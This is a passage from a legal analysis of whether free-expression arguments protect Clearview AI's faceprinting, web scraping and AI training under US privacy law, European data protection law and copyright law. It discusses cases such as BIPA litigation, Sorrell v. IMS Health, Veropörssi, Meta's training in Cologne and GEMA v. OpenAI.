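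At the justification stage, the commissioner has a stronger case than Alberta had. The Alberta rule failed because it would have required consent for every picture of a person that a search engine indexed. A de-listing order concerns a few results, and a judge can weigh the harm they do to the person against the public's interest in finding them, so minimal impairment is much easier to show. Google's best reply may be that if thousands of people made similar requests, a search engine might find it cheaper to remove pages than to contest each request, and the public would lose access to pages that no judge had considered.

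## Clearview AI and the First Amendment

Clearview AI has argued in US courts, as in Canada, that copying photographs, turning them into faceprints and selling the results is speech. Judges in Illinois and Vermont were willing to treat some of this as speech but let the privacy claims go ahead. None of them struck down any part of a privacy law, although the Alberta judge did.

The courts were ruling on motions to dismiss, in which a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether the suit can continue. Clearview could still have raised its defence at trial, with evidence.

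### Illinois requires consent for faceprints

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) requires companies to notify people and get their written consent before capturing their fingerprints, iris scans or faceprints. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under this law in May 2020, together with groups representing people with particular reason to fear identification, such as survivors of domestic violence and undocumented immigrants. The ACLU argued that faceprinting is conduct. It accepted that publishing a photograph is speech, but compared measuring the face in it to extracting a DNA profile from the traces someone leaves on a water bottle.

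Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson of the Cook County Circuit Court did not go that far. In August 2021 she held that the First Amendment gives Clearview's faceprinting some protection because it involves "expression and its predicates". The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief against Clearview, quoted the passage. A predicate is a step someone must take before they can speak, such as filming a police officer before publishing the film. Clearview must make faceprints before it can tell a customer who is in a picture.

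The judge applied intermediate scrutiny because she considered BIPA content-neutral. The Act lets Clearview collect and republish public photographs and give an opinion about who is in them, according to JURIST's *Illinois court denies Clearview AI's motion to dismiss privacy lawsuit* (2021). The company may also use faceprints if it gives notice and gets consent. But Clearview can't identify a stranger without measuring the face, so the freedom to give an opinion is of little use to it.

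The law passed the test because Illinois had an important interest in privacy and security, and because it is hard to help people once their biometrics are compromised, since they can't change their faces as they would a stolen password. Requiring consent was "no greater than necessary" because it returned control to the people at risk. When Clearview complained about the damage to its business, the judge answered that the company had "forged ahead and blindly created billions of faceprints" without regard to whether this was legal in every state.

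*ACLU v. Clearview AI*, a commentary from the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, sees a tension with *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants*, a 2020 Supreme Court case about automated phone calls. Congress had banned such calls to mobile phones but exempted calls to collect government-backed debts, and the Court held that this exemption made the law content-based. BIPA also has exemptions, for many financial institutions and for contractors working for state and local government, but these depend on who collects a faceprint, whereas the exemption in *Barr* depended on what the caller said.

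Federal judge Sharon Johnson Coleman in Chicago reached the same result in February 2022 in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, which combined suits from Illinois and New York. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Valentine's Day Order Gives No Love to Clearview AI's First Amendment Arguments* (2022) explains that the plaintiffs complained about both the scraping and the harvesting of biometric data. The judge treated the harvesting as conduct that went beyond handling photographs.

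The judge used a test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. When an activity has "both speech and nonspeech elements", the government can regulate the nonspeech part if it has an important interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. She found that Illinois had such an interest because faces are easy to observe, and that the law was narrow enough because residents could still choose to share their biometrics.

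EFF agreed with the result but preferred different reasoning. It would treat faceprinting as protected because it is a necessary step toward speech, but apply intermediate scrutiny because Clearview's faceprints do not address a matter of public concern and its purposes are purely commercial. The difference would matter to a newspaper that used faceprints to identify soldiers in a video of a massacre. EFF's reasons for intermediate scrutiny would not apply to the newspaper, but under *O'Brien* a restriction on its faceprinting would still face only intermediate scrutiny.

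### Vermont uses its consumer protection law

Vermont had no law like BIPA, so in 2020 its attorney general sued Clearview for unfair and deceptive business practices. The state wanted the company to remove Vermonters' pictures from its database. Judge Helen Toor let the case continue that September (VTDigger, 2020).

The Vermont Superior Court's *Ruling on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* separates Clearview's activities more finely than the Illinois decisions do. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so it could not protect Clearview's allegedly false claims about its accuracy and customers. It also did not protect weak data security, which communicates nothing. The judge found it harder to decide whether the app itself was speech.

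She compared the app to the software in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli*, which told users when to buy and sell currency futures. An appeal court had held that the software was not protected speech because its marketing told users to follow its instructions mechanically. Clearview's app is arguably similar, since the user uploads a picture and matching pictures appear. But it also resembles a search engine, and some courts have protected search results because choosing and ordering them involves editorial judgement.

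Judge Toor did not decide whether the app was speech. She found that even if it was, the state's action was content-neutral, because the state objected to identifying people without their consent and not to what the photographs showed. She also found that the action survived intermediate scrutiny. The state estimated that its proposed order would leave more than 99 percent of the database intact, and Clearview could presumably add Vermonters again if they consented.

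Clearview complained that Vermont had singled it out and left Google alone. The judge replied that, according to the state, Google had developed facial recognition but had not put it into its search engine. A similar comparison helped Clearview in Alberta, where the consent rule also covered ordinary search engines. BIPA and the Vermont suit were narrower than Alberta's rule, so neither threatened ordinary image search.

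### How the suits ended

The ACLU case ended in a settlement. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) permanently bars Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its faceprint database. It also bars access for Illinois state and local agencies, including police, until May 2027. Federal agencies and police in other states can still use the database, so Clearview kept much of its main market. Clearview admitted no liability, and the court made no final decision on the merits.

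The federal class action is still unresolved. An unusual settlement would have given the people in the database 23 percent of the proceeds if someone bought Clearview. Biometric Update's *Vermont judge weighs jurisdiction claims in lawsuit against Clearview AI* reports that 22 state attorneys general opposed the deal, which did not require the changes they wanted to the company's practices.

In July 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit threw out the settlement. According to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*, the court objected that nobody representing the nationwide class had agreed to such "meager" benefits. Bilyk (2026), in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn't represent everyone involved, judges say*, adds that the judges thought the deal largely served to preserve the lawyers' chance of a large payment later. The decision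 did not change the 2022 First Amendment ruling.

Vermont never got a final ruling on its claims. In December 2023, Judge Toor refused to decide the case without a trial. Bloomberg Law's *Vermont Loses Summary Judgment Bid in Clearview Privacy Case* (2023) quotes her remark that technology was changing too quickly, "and with it the norms of society are changing". Another judge then dismissed the suit because the state had filed it in the wrong county. The attorney general filed again in 2025, but that December Judge Daniel Richardson held that Vermont's courts had no jurisdiction over Clearview.

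Clearview had no customers in Vermont and had not aimed its scraping at the state. The Vermont Superior Court's *Decision on Clearview's Motion (#1) to Dismiss* (2025) finds that having Vermonters' faces in the database links Clearview to those people but not to the state. British Columbia's appeal court reached the opposite conclusion two months later. Vermont's attorney general, Charity Clark, told VTDigger, "We aren't the purchaser; we are the purchased." She asked the legislature to act and said her office was considering its options. A developer that scrapes the whole web could use the same defence in a state where it has no customers, although a popular chatbot has customers in every state.

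Clearview also lost a free speech argument in California, where immigrants' rights activists are suing it. California's anti-SLAPP law lets a defendant seek early dismissal of a suit over speech on a public issue. Dinzeo (2025), in *Clearview AI can't use free-speech law to escape California biometric privacy suit*, reported a May 2025 ruling by a state appeal court that this law does not protect building a searchable database of faces to supply to police. The opinion is unpublished, according to Bloomberg Law, so other California courts generally cannot rely on it. It also interprets a state statute, and the First Amendment protects much speech that is not about public issues.

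### *Sorrell v. IMS Health*

Clearview's strongest precedent is a 2011 Supreme Court decision about another Vermont privacy law. When pharmacies fill prescriptions, they record which doctor prescribed which drug. Many sold these records to companies such as IMS Health, which analysed them and leased reports on doctors' prescribing habits to drug manufacturers. The manufacturers' salespeople used the reports to decide which doctors to visit and what to tell them.

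Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records or disclosing them for marketing unless the doctor consented, and barred manufacturers from using them for marketing. Researchers and the state's programme for promoting cheaper generic drugs could still obtain them.

The Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", and saw a strong argument that the prescription records were speech, because facts are the starting point for much of what people most need to say. Clearview's business fits the quoted words quite well, since it creates information about who is in a photograph and sells it to customers. BIPA, like the Vermont law, prohibits this unless someone consents.

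The Court left open whether every restriction on data is a restriction on speech. Vermont had asked for an exception to the rule that information is speech, but the Court said it did not need to decide this because the law singled out particular speakers and a particular message. Vermont wanted to make salespeople less persuasive, yet it let people with other messages use the same records. The Court added that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had allowed disclosure only in a few narrow circumstances, as the federal health privacy law does. This is a little surprising, because it means a state may be safer restricting more speech, provided it treats speakers alike.

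Judge Toor distinguished *Sorrell* because Vermont's consumer protection law applies to businesses in general. BIPA is also easier to defend than the prescription law in *Sorrell*. BIPA exempts banks and some contractors, but nothing suggests that Illinois preferred their messages to Clearview's.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in *Sorrell*, thought the prescription law was ordinary economic regulation. He warned that judges who applied demanding scrutiny to such laws would second-guess legislatures on commercial policy, as the Court did in the early twentieth century when it struck down limits on working hours.

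### Is data speech?

The law professor Jane Bambauer set out the theory behind Clearview's argument in *Is Data Speech?*, a 2014 article. She argues that the First Amendment protects the creation of knowledge, so when it is unclear whether something counts as speech, courts should apply the First Amendment if the government is regulating it to stop people from learning something. In her view, privacy laws nearly always meet this condition, because legislators worry about data when people can learn something from it. She concludes that data is speech in every context relevant to privacy debates.

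Her test does not cover everything done with data. A noise limit for a data centre would raise no First Amendment problem, because the government's reason for imposing it would be unrelated to what the computers are learning.

*Brief of Amici First Amendment Clinic at Duke Law* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2020) supported Clearview in the ACLU case. Bambauer's theory exposes a weakness in the rulings against the company. The judges called the laws content-neutral because nobody objected to what the photographs showed. But people object to Clearview because it gives information, their names, to strangers. Illinois's interest in anonymity is therefore hard to separate from what the app communicates.

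Illinois also has an interest in preventing thieves from using stolen biometrics to impersonate people, and this harm does not depend on anyone learning anything from Clearview. This security interest therefore supports BIPA better than the privacy interest does, at least under Bambauer's test.

Neil Richards, a privacy law scholar, replied in 2015 that the slogan "data is speech" is too simple. He argued that most of a modern economy depends on data, so applying strict scrutiny to every rule about data would leave governments unable to regulate much of commerce. He reads *Sorrell* as a case about discrimination between speakers and considers most privacy law constitutional. His economic argument is a good one against strict scrutiny for all data laws, but it is less convincing as an argument that data isn't speech, because a judge can't determine which data laws restrict speech from the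 inconvenience of a rule's consequences.

Another reply separates speech from the way the speaker got the information. Eidelman, an ACLU lawyer, compared Clearview's argument to that of a burglar who breaks into a house to get documents for an exposé. The break-in is still burglary, even though the exposé is speech. The analogy works if capturing a faceprint without consent is a wrong in itself, as breaking into a house is. Clearview would answer that it took photographs anyone could see. Even Judge Richardson thought Clearview was sorting public information and not creating anything new. Judge Coleman, however, emphasised the plaintiffs' allegation that faceprints are not public information.

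In September 2026, Spokeo and other people-search websites sued Connecticut's attorney general over a state law that lets people delete online profiles containing their personal information. They say the law singles out companies that publish publicly available material, according to Law360's *Spokeo Says Conn. Privacy Law Targets Protected Speech*. The case could test *Sorrell* more directly. These websites publish names and addresses in words, so Connecticut will find it harder than Illinois did to argue that it is regulating a technical process.

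### Gathering text for training

A company that scrapes text to train a model could claim a right to gather information. The Supreme Court said in *Zemel v. Rusk*, a 1965 case about travel to Cuba, that the right to speak does not include an unrestrained right to gather information. Lower courts have since recognised a narrower right. In *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), the Seventh Circuit stopped Illinois from using its eavesdropping law against people who openly recorded police in public, reasoning that the right to publish a recording includes the right to make it.

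*Sandvig v. Barr* applied this idea to scraping. Academic researchers wanted to create false profiles on job websites to test whether the sites discriminated by race or sex. They feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, because the sites' terms of service forbade false profiles and scraping.

In 2018 a federal judge let the plaintiffs' First Amendment claim proceed. He compared scraping a public website to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes. In 2020 he decided that the anti-hacking law did not cover the planned research, so he never ruled on whether the First Amendment protected it.

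*hiQ v. LinkedIn* was also mostly about the anti-hacking law. hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which staff might leave. When LinkedIn told it to stop and blocked its bots, hiQ sued and won a preliminary injunction. The federal appeal court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction in 2019 and again in 2022, because scraping public pages probably did not break the anti-hacking law. But the trial judge later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. Judge Toor noted that the Ninth Circuit had said in 2019 that website owners might still sue scrapers for breach of contract, copyright infringement or breach of privacy.

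The First Amendment binds only government, so a developer cannot use it against a private website that blocks its bots. The developer has a better argument if a prosecutor charges it or a court orders it to pay damages, but it may still lose. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a source sue newspapers that had broken a promise to keep his name secret, because the law on promises applied to everyone and the newspapers had chosen to make the promise. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that agreed to a website's terms before scraping it.

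Suppose instead that a state required consent before anyone trained a model on posts containing personal information. The developer would argue that training is a predicate to its model's speech. This argument requires a court to accept that the model's answers are somebody's speech. If it does, the state would have a harder time than Illinois had:

- BIPA regulates one kind of measurement and leaves the photographs alone, whereas this rule would restrict the use of the words themselves.
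- Posts often discuss politicians, employers or wars, so EFF's reason for applying intermediate scrutiny to Clearview would not fit all of them.
- A stolen post usually does less lasting harm than a stolen faceprint, so the state's security interest would be weaker.
- Developers could not realistically ask everyone mentioned in billions of posts, so requiring consent might amount to a ban.

The state could defend the rule more easily if it covered only data such as medical records or home addresses, or only models that reveal this data to users. The state would then have a stronger interest and restrict less speech, although it would have to avoid favouring some speakers over others, which Vermont failed to do in *Sorrell*.

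### Copyright has its own protection for speech

Copyright law also restricts scraping and training, but a developer sued for infringement usually cannot raise a separate First Amendment defence. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Supreme Court said that copyright law has "built-in First Amendment accommodations". Copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts and ideas in it, and fair use allows some copying of the expression too. As long as Congress leaves these traditional limits in place, courts don't normally subject copyright law to further First Amendment review. If Congress abolished fair use for AI training, a developer could argue that it had removed a protection on which the Court relied in *Eldred*.

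Judges decide fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. None of them directly covers the public's interest in getting information, although copying for a new purpose, such as criticism or search, is more likely to count as fair use. Training disputes have therefore mostly been about purpose and markets.

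The main rulings from 2025 came from trial judges, who disagreed:

- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a judge in Delaware rejected fair use. Ross had used a competitor's summaries of legal points to train a legal search tool, which did not generate text.
- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims.
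- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had produced too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought that training on books without permission would be illegal in many other cases, because a model can flood the market with competing works.

The two California judges disagreed about how much a model resembles a human reader. Judge Alsup compared authors' complaints about competition from the model to complaints about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Judge Chhabria rejected the comparison because a child who learns to write cannot produce enormous numbers of competing books.

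Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, which heard argument in December 2025. Its decision will bind federal trial judges in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but not those in California or New York, where authors and publishers have brought many of the suits against AI developers. Because Ross's tool did not generate text, a court can accept the ruling against Ross and still find that training a chatbot is fair use.

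## Mass data collection and AI training under European law

European privacy law protects information about people even after it becomes public. A company therefore needs a legal ground under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, to copy public posts by people in the EU or to train a model on them. The company might be able to invoke free expression, either by claiming one of privacy law's exemptions for expression or by arguing that a restriction violates Article 10 of the European Convention. Two Finnish companies lost after making both arguments about data that the state itself had made public.

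### Finland's tax records

In Finland, anyone can ask the tax office what another person earned. For several years, a company called Satakunnan Markkinapörssi collected this income data and printed it in a newspaper, *Veropörssi*. The newspaper listed about 1.2 million people whose income exceeded certain thresholds, sorted by municipality and income bracket, and gave each person's income to the nearest €100. It also carried some articles, but it existed mainly to publish the lists. A sister company, Satamedia, used the same data to run a text-message service. For about €2, customers could text a person's name and municipality and receive that person's income. People could have their data removed on request.

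Some of them complained, and Finland's data protection ombudsman asked the country's Data Protection Board to stop the companies. The Board refused, and so did an administrative court. The Supreme Administrative Court then asked the EU's highest court, in Luxembourg, how to interpret the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR.

Finnish data protection law exempted files that contained only material the media had already published. The European Court of Justice rejected this exemption in *Veropörssi* (2008), because it would let a government end the protection of any data by publishing it. For the same reason, scraping a post is not exempt from European data protection law just because the post was public.

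The companies did better on the directive's exemptions for processing carried out "solely for journalistic purposes", which the judges read broadly. An activity could qualify if its sole object was to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, whatever the medium and even if the publisher was an amateur or sought a profit. However, an exemption could go no further than was strictly necessary to reconcile privacy with free expression. The judges left the Finnish court to decide whether the companies qualified.

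This definition seemed broad enough to cover a text-message service. But in 2009 the Finnish court decided that publishing the whole database was not journalism, and the Board then forbade the companies to publish the data in the same way and on the same scale as before. The companies took Finland to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

### Why the companies lost in Strasbourg

A chamber of the Strasbourg court ruled against the companies in 2015, and its Grand Chamber agreed in June 2017 by fifteen votes to two. McCully (2018) writes in *Satakunnan Markkinapörssi Oy and Satamedia Oy v. Finland (Eur. Ct. H.R.)* that the case was the first in which the Grand Chamber considered whether applying data protection law to a media outlet's publishing violated Article 10.

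The judges accepted that the ban had a clear enough basis in law and protected other people's rights. To decide whether it was necessary, they had to balance the companies' expression against the taxpayers' privacy under Article 8. They started from the factors in *Von Hannover*: public debate, how well known the person is, and how the publisher got the material. In *Case Law, Strasbourg*, a critique of the judgment, Voorhoof (2017) lists the others as the subject of the report, the person's earlier conduct, the content, form and consequences of the publication, whether the information is true, and how severe the penalty is.

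The companies' data was accurate, and the companies had not obtained it illegally. But most of the people listed were private individuals, and the judges were not persuaded that the lists contributed to public debate. Tax records are accessible so that people can discuss matters of public interest, but that did not mean the public had an interest in the bulk distribution of raw data "without any analytical input". The companies replied that their lists let readers see the results of tax policy. The judges thought the lists mostly let curious people rank their neighbours by wealth, and used the word "voyeurism".

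The scale of the publication also counted against the companies, which had published data on ten to twenty times as many people as any other media organisation in Finland. They had avoided the usual channels through which journalists got tax data. Releasing the records in print and by text message made them far easier to consult than the legislature had intended. The judges said that people can invoke their right to privacy under Article 8 even for neutral facts, if someone collects and distributes those facts together in a way that affects private life. That reasoning fits scraping well, since ten years of a person's posts may reveal far more than any single post.

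The penalty was light because the companies could still publish tax data on a smaller scale. Since the lists were neither political speech nor part of a public debate, Finland had a wide margin of appreciation. The judges said they would need strong reasons to replace the Finnish courts' balancing with their own, and they found none.

Voorhoof objects that the Strasbourg court had never before required journalists to add analysis to what they publish, and that nobody had shown that the lists harmed anyone. He also points out that the court didn't explain at what scale publication becomes unlawful. This last objection seems right, because a newspaper planning a searchable database of farm subsidies could not tell from the judgment how many names would be too many. The two dissenting judges complained that the majority had used "ill-defined and diffuse privacy interests" to stop journalists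 from publishing accurate information.

The case might still help an AI developer. The majority stressed that Finland had left the companies free to collect the raw data, which it called "an activity which goes to the heart of press freedom", and had restricted only its distribution. A developer also collects data in bulk and doesn't publish it. But the judges were protecting collection as a preparatory step in journalism, so the developer would have to show that training is a comparable step. Its argument would also weaken if the finished model gave out personal details about private individuals to anyone who typed in their names, roughly as Satamedia's service did.

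### Who can use the journalism exemption?

The GDPR replaced the 1995 directive in 2018. Article 85 of the GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression in their national laws. They must exempt journalism and academic, artistic or literary expression from most of the GDPR's rules where this is necessary to reconcile the two. Without such exemptions, a politician could demand that a reporter hand over or delete her notes about him.

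Voorhoof notes that Article 85 of the GDPR no longer contains the word "solely", and that the preamble calls for a broad reading of journalism. He thinks the Grand Chamber went in the opposite direction. The removal of "solely" may matter less than he suggests, because the same passage of the preamble still refers to processing "solely for journalistic purposes".

Under the 2008 definition, a chatbot developer could at least argue that its work is journalism, because it offers information and ideas to the public and neither its profits nor its choice of medium disqualifies it. Later rulings make that argument difficult. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU court said that a web page may qualify as journalism but that the search engine linking to it does not appear to. In *Buivids* (2019), about a man who filmed officers in a Latvian police station and put the video on YouTube, the court accepted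 that an amateur can be a journalist but added that not everything people post online about others is journalism. A general-purpose model, trained on whatever its developer could collect, looks more like the search engine than the video. A newspaper that trained a model to search leaked documents for a story would have a much better claim to an exemption, and so might a university linguist. Because each member state writes its own exemptions, the same project could qualify in one country but not another.

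In the EU, a search engine must comply with data protection law, and free expression counts mostly as an interest of the people searching, whereas in Canada, the Alberta judge in the Clearview case treated a search engine's indexing as valuable expression.

### Legitimate interests

Developers who train on personal data without consent usually rely on another of the GDPR's legal grounds, called legitimate interests. It applies if three conditions hold:

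1. The company, or someone else, has a lawful interest that is real and clearly stated.
2. Using the personal data is necessary for that interest, meaning that no less intrusive method would work as well.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not override it.

In September 2024 the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) how these conditions apply to AI models. The EDPB brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. Its *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), adopted that December, accepted that developers can rely on legitimate interests. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models*, a summary for technology lawyers, mentions two of the Board's examples: a conversational assistant and AI used to improve cybersecurity. Even when developers rely on legitimate interests, their use of personal data must be strictly necessary.

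The third condition depends largely on what people could reasonably expect. The Board considers whether the data were public, what relationship the person had with the developer, where the data came from and what privacy settings were available. It does not say how any particular case should be decided. Nils Lölfing, a technology lawyer, counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the Opinion (Lölfing, in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*), and expects national regulators to diverge.

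The Opinion does consider free expression, but mostly as a right that weighs against the developer. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, a law firm's commentary, lists it among the rights of the people whose data a developer uses. The Board worries that people may start to censor themselves if they know that companies scrape everything. A developer could try to invoke free expression too, because the first condition lets a company rely on other people's interests as well as its own, and a chatbot's users have an interest in receiving information.

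### Meta's training on public posts

Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train its models on public posts, comments and photographs from adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe, starting on 27 May. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an order to stop it. The court heard the case on 22 May and refused the order the next day. This was an urgent proceeding with only a summary review, so Meta had to show only that its factual claims were more likely true than false. No further appeal was possible, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025), although a full trial could still reach a different result.

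The judgment, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, goes through the three conditions in order. Meta easily met the first, which requires a legitimate interest. It wanted to offer an assistant adapted to regional customs, and a commercial interest can be legitimate.

On necessity, the consumer organisation suggested that Meta could use anonymised or artificial data, or only people's conversations with its AI. The judges saw no sufficiently reliable alternative. The organisation also argued that Meta had to show that it needed every item of data. The judges answered that nobody could meet this requirement, so imposing it would rule out legitimate interests as a legal basis for training, even though the EDPB had accepted them.

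The balance between Meta's interests and those of its users was closer. The posts were already public and search engines could find them, so training on them added little exposure. The judges noted that a model is not an archive of posts. Meta had also taken steps to remove identifying details. But a model may memorise personal information and repeat it to many users, and Meta could not easily delete that information after training.

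The judges found that only people who posted after 26 June 2024 should have expected the training. Meta had first announced that month that training would start on that date, but postponed it after regulators objected. The judges added that AI companies' habit of scraping the web, which may itself be abusive, could not determine what people were entitled to expect. Hamburg's privacy commissioner, who spoke at the hearing, would have chosen a later date, 27 May 2025.

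The judges still allowed training on older posts, because users had about six weeks before training began to object or make their posts private. This reasoning doesn't work for someone who appears in a friend's photographs, because only the friend could object. Schools and clubs could not object on behalf of the people in their posts. The judges conceded both points, but thought the likely harm to these people was small.

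The weakest part of the ruling concerns sensitive data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using data about matters such as health, religion and political opinions, unless an exception applies. In an earlier case involving Meta, the EU court had held that a single sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under this prohibition if the company collects the data together and can't separate the sensitive items from the rest. One exception covers facts that people have plainly made public about themselves, but not what they post about others. Meta's dataset was certain to include such posts.

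The Cologne court avoided this by relying on *GC and Others v. CNIL*, a 2019 ruling in which the EU court held that the prohibition applies to a search engine only once somebody asks it to remove a result. The Cologne court extended this rule to training, so that Meta would have to act only after a request. It argued that the EU, which had just passed an AI Act meant to make Europe a leader in the field, could not have intended to make it impossible to train large models there. It acknowledged that a full trial might require referring a question to the EU court. A removal request achieves much less against a model than against a search engine, which can drop a link, because Meta promised only to leave the data out of future training.

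Free expression does not seem to have played a part in the decision, though it could have supported this borrowed rule. The 2019 ruling protects search engines partly because people use them to exercise their freedom of information, and Meta could have argued that people use its assistant in the same way. The Cologne judges instead described Meta's purpose as mainly commercial and weighed it against users' rights to privacy and data protection. Meta won based on its business interest and an EU policy of encouraging AI.

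Taylor Wessing's *OLG Köln zu Training von Meta-KI-Modellen mit Nutzerdaten* (2025) describes the court's reasoning as an important reference for any company that wants to train AI on its users' or customers' data. The reasoning is less useful to a company that scrapes other people's websites, because Meta could notify its users and offer them a form for objecting, whereas a scraper usually has no contact with the people whose data it copies. The judges remarked that scraping would intrude considerably further on people's rights because safeguards like Meta's would not work there.

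### A second refusal and a proposal to change the GDPR

In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein refused a Dutch foundation's application against the same training because it was not urgent enough, so the ruling added little on whether the training was lawful. The English text of the ruling at PPC Land (2025) quotes Meta's notice to users, which covered all the public information they had shared since creating their accounts. For some users that means well over a decade of posts, nearly all from before the date when the Cologne judges thought training became foreseeable.

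The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. One new article would confirm that a company can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI, subject to the usual balancing of interests and an unconditional right to object. Another provision would let a developer proceed if some sensitive data remains in its dataset despite efforts to exclude it. That would give the Cologne judges' solution the legislative basis it needs. The Commission did not propose to add AI training to the forms of expression that Article 85 protects.

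### European action against Clearview AI

Clearview AI had none of the advantages that helped Meta. The people in its database had no account with it and no notice, and faceprints that identify people are sensitive data under Article 9. Regulators in five European countries fined the company:

| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
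| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the regulator's order |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million if the violations continued |

Austria's regulator also found in 2023 that Clearview had broken the law, but did not fine it.

Clearview argued in Canada and the United States that its business was expression, but in Europe it argued mainly that the law did not apply to it because it had no office or customers in the EU. The GDPR applies to a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU, and the regulators found that Clearview's did. Clearview did not formally object to the Dutch decision, and the Dutch regulator said the company therefore could not appeal. No European court appears to have considered whether making faceprints is expression.

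If Clearview had raised Article 10, it would have faced the same reasoning as in the Finnish case, but with weaker facts. Its database is thousands of times larger than *Veropörssi*'s lists, most of the people in it are private individuals, and it sells search results to police forces rather than the public. Clearview would struggle to show that these searches contribute to public debate. It could argue that they help solve crimes, but that public safety argument would not make the searches more like journalism.

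The British case against Clearview has gone furthest in the courts. In 2023 a tribunal held that the Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction to fine the company or issue it an enforcement notice, because it worked for foreign governments' law enforcement and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal allowed much of the commissioner's appeal in October 2025. Clearview then took the case to the Court of Appeal, which began a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026.

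Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, describes Clearview's three grounds of appeal, relying on a filing by Privacy International, a charity that supports the commissioner. The judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in the UK, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers, and whether work for foreign states takes it outside UK data protection law. None of these grounds concerns expression. If Clearview loses on jurisdiction, it could presumably still contest the fine itself, and might then argue that the enforcement notice violates Article 10, which British courts apply through the Human Rights Act.

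### Why expression cannot create a copyright exception

A developer that satisfies privacy law may still infringe copyright, and European judges have left free expression even less room in copyright law than in privacy law. EU copyright law lists exceptions for purposes such as quotation, parody and news reporting, whereas US fair use is an open standard that judges can apply to new technologies.

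In July 2019 the EU court ruled on whether free expression can add to this list, in three cases from Germany:

- In *Funke Medien*, a newspaper group had published leaked military reports about the war in Afghanistan, and the German government sued for copyright infringement.
- In *Spiegel Online*, a news site had published a politician's old manuscript to show that he had misled the public about it.
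- In *Pelham*, a music producer had looped about two seconds of a recording by the band Kraftwerk.

The court held that press freedom and artistic freedom cannot justify an exception that is not on the list. The legislature had already balanced copyright against expression when it wrote the exceptions, and national judges who added their own would undo the uniform rules the directive was meant to create. The reasoning resembles *Eldred*, but German judges, unlike American ones, cannot find that a new use is fair.

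Free expression still influences how judges interpret the existing rules. National courts must read the exceptions in a way that keeps them effective for journalists and artists. In *Pelham*, the court also used artistic freedom to limit copyright itself. If a musician changes a sample so much that a listener can't recognise it, the sample is not a reproduction and needs no exception.

The copyright exceptions that matter most for training are the two the EU added in 2019 for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. One allows research organisations and cultural institutions to copy works for scientific research. The other allows anyone with lawful access to a work, including companies, to copy it for text and data mining unless the copyright owner has reserved that right. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. A newspaper can therefore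 withdraw its articles from commercial training. A developer cannot defend training on them as an exercise of its freedom of expression, because that would require a new exception of the kind the court refused in 2019.

Developers can still argue for a broad reading of "text and data mining", but the Munich Regional Court rejected one in *GEMA v. OpenAI* in November 2025. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs almost word for word in response to simple prompts. The court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics, since anyone could extract them. The mining exception covers copies made to analyse a work, and the court considered that memorising the work went beyond that. It also held OpenAI, rather than the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the outputs. The ruling was open to appeal.

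*Pelham* could not have helped OpenAI much, because the lyrics were easy to recognise, but it could help a developer whose model has learned from a song without being able to reproduce it. A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model which stores no copies of its training images is not itself an infringing copy. That decision applied a British statute, but it shows that the outcome of a case can depend on whether the court considers model weights to contain works.

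A Hungarian court referred the issue to the EU court in 2025 in *Like Company v. Google*. A press publisher had sued Google over a chatbot answer that summarised its article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court asked whether such an answer communicates the article to the public, whether training reproduces the works used, whether the mining exception covers that reproduction, and whether Google is responsible for the chatbot's output.

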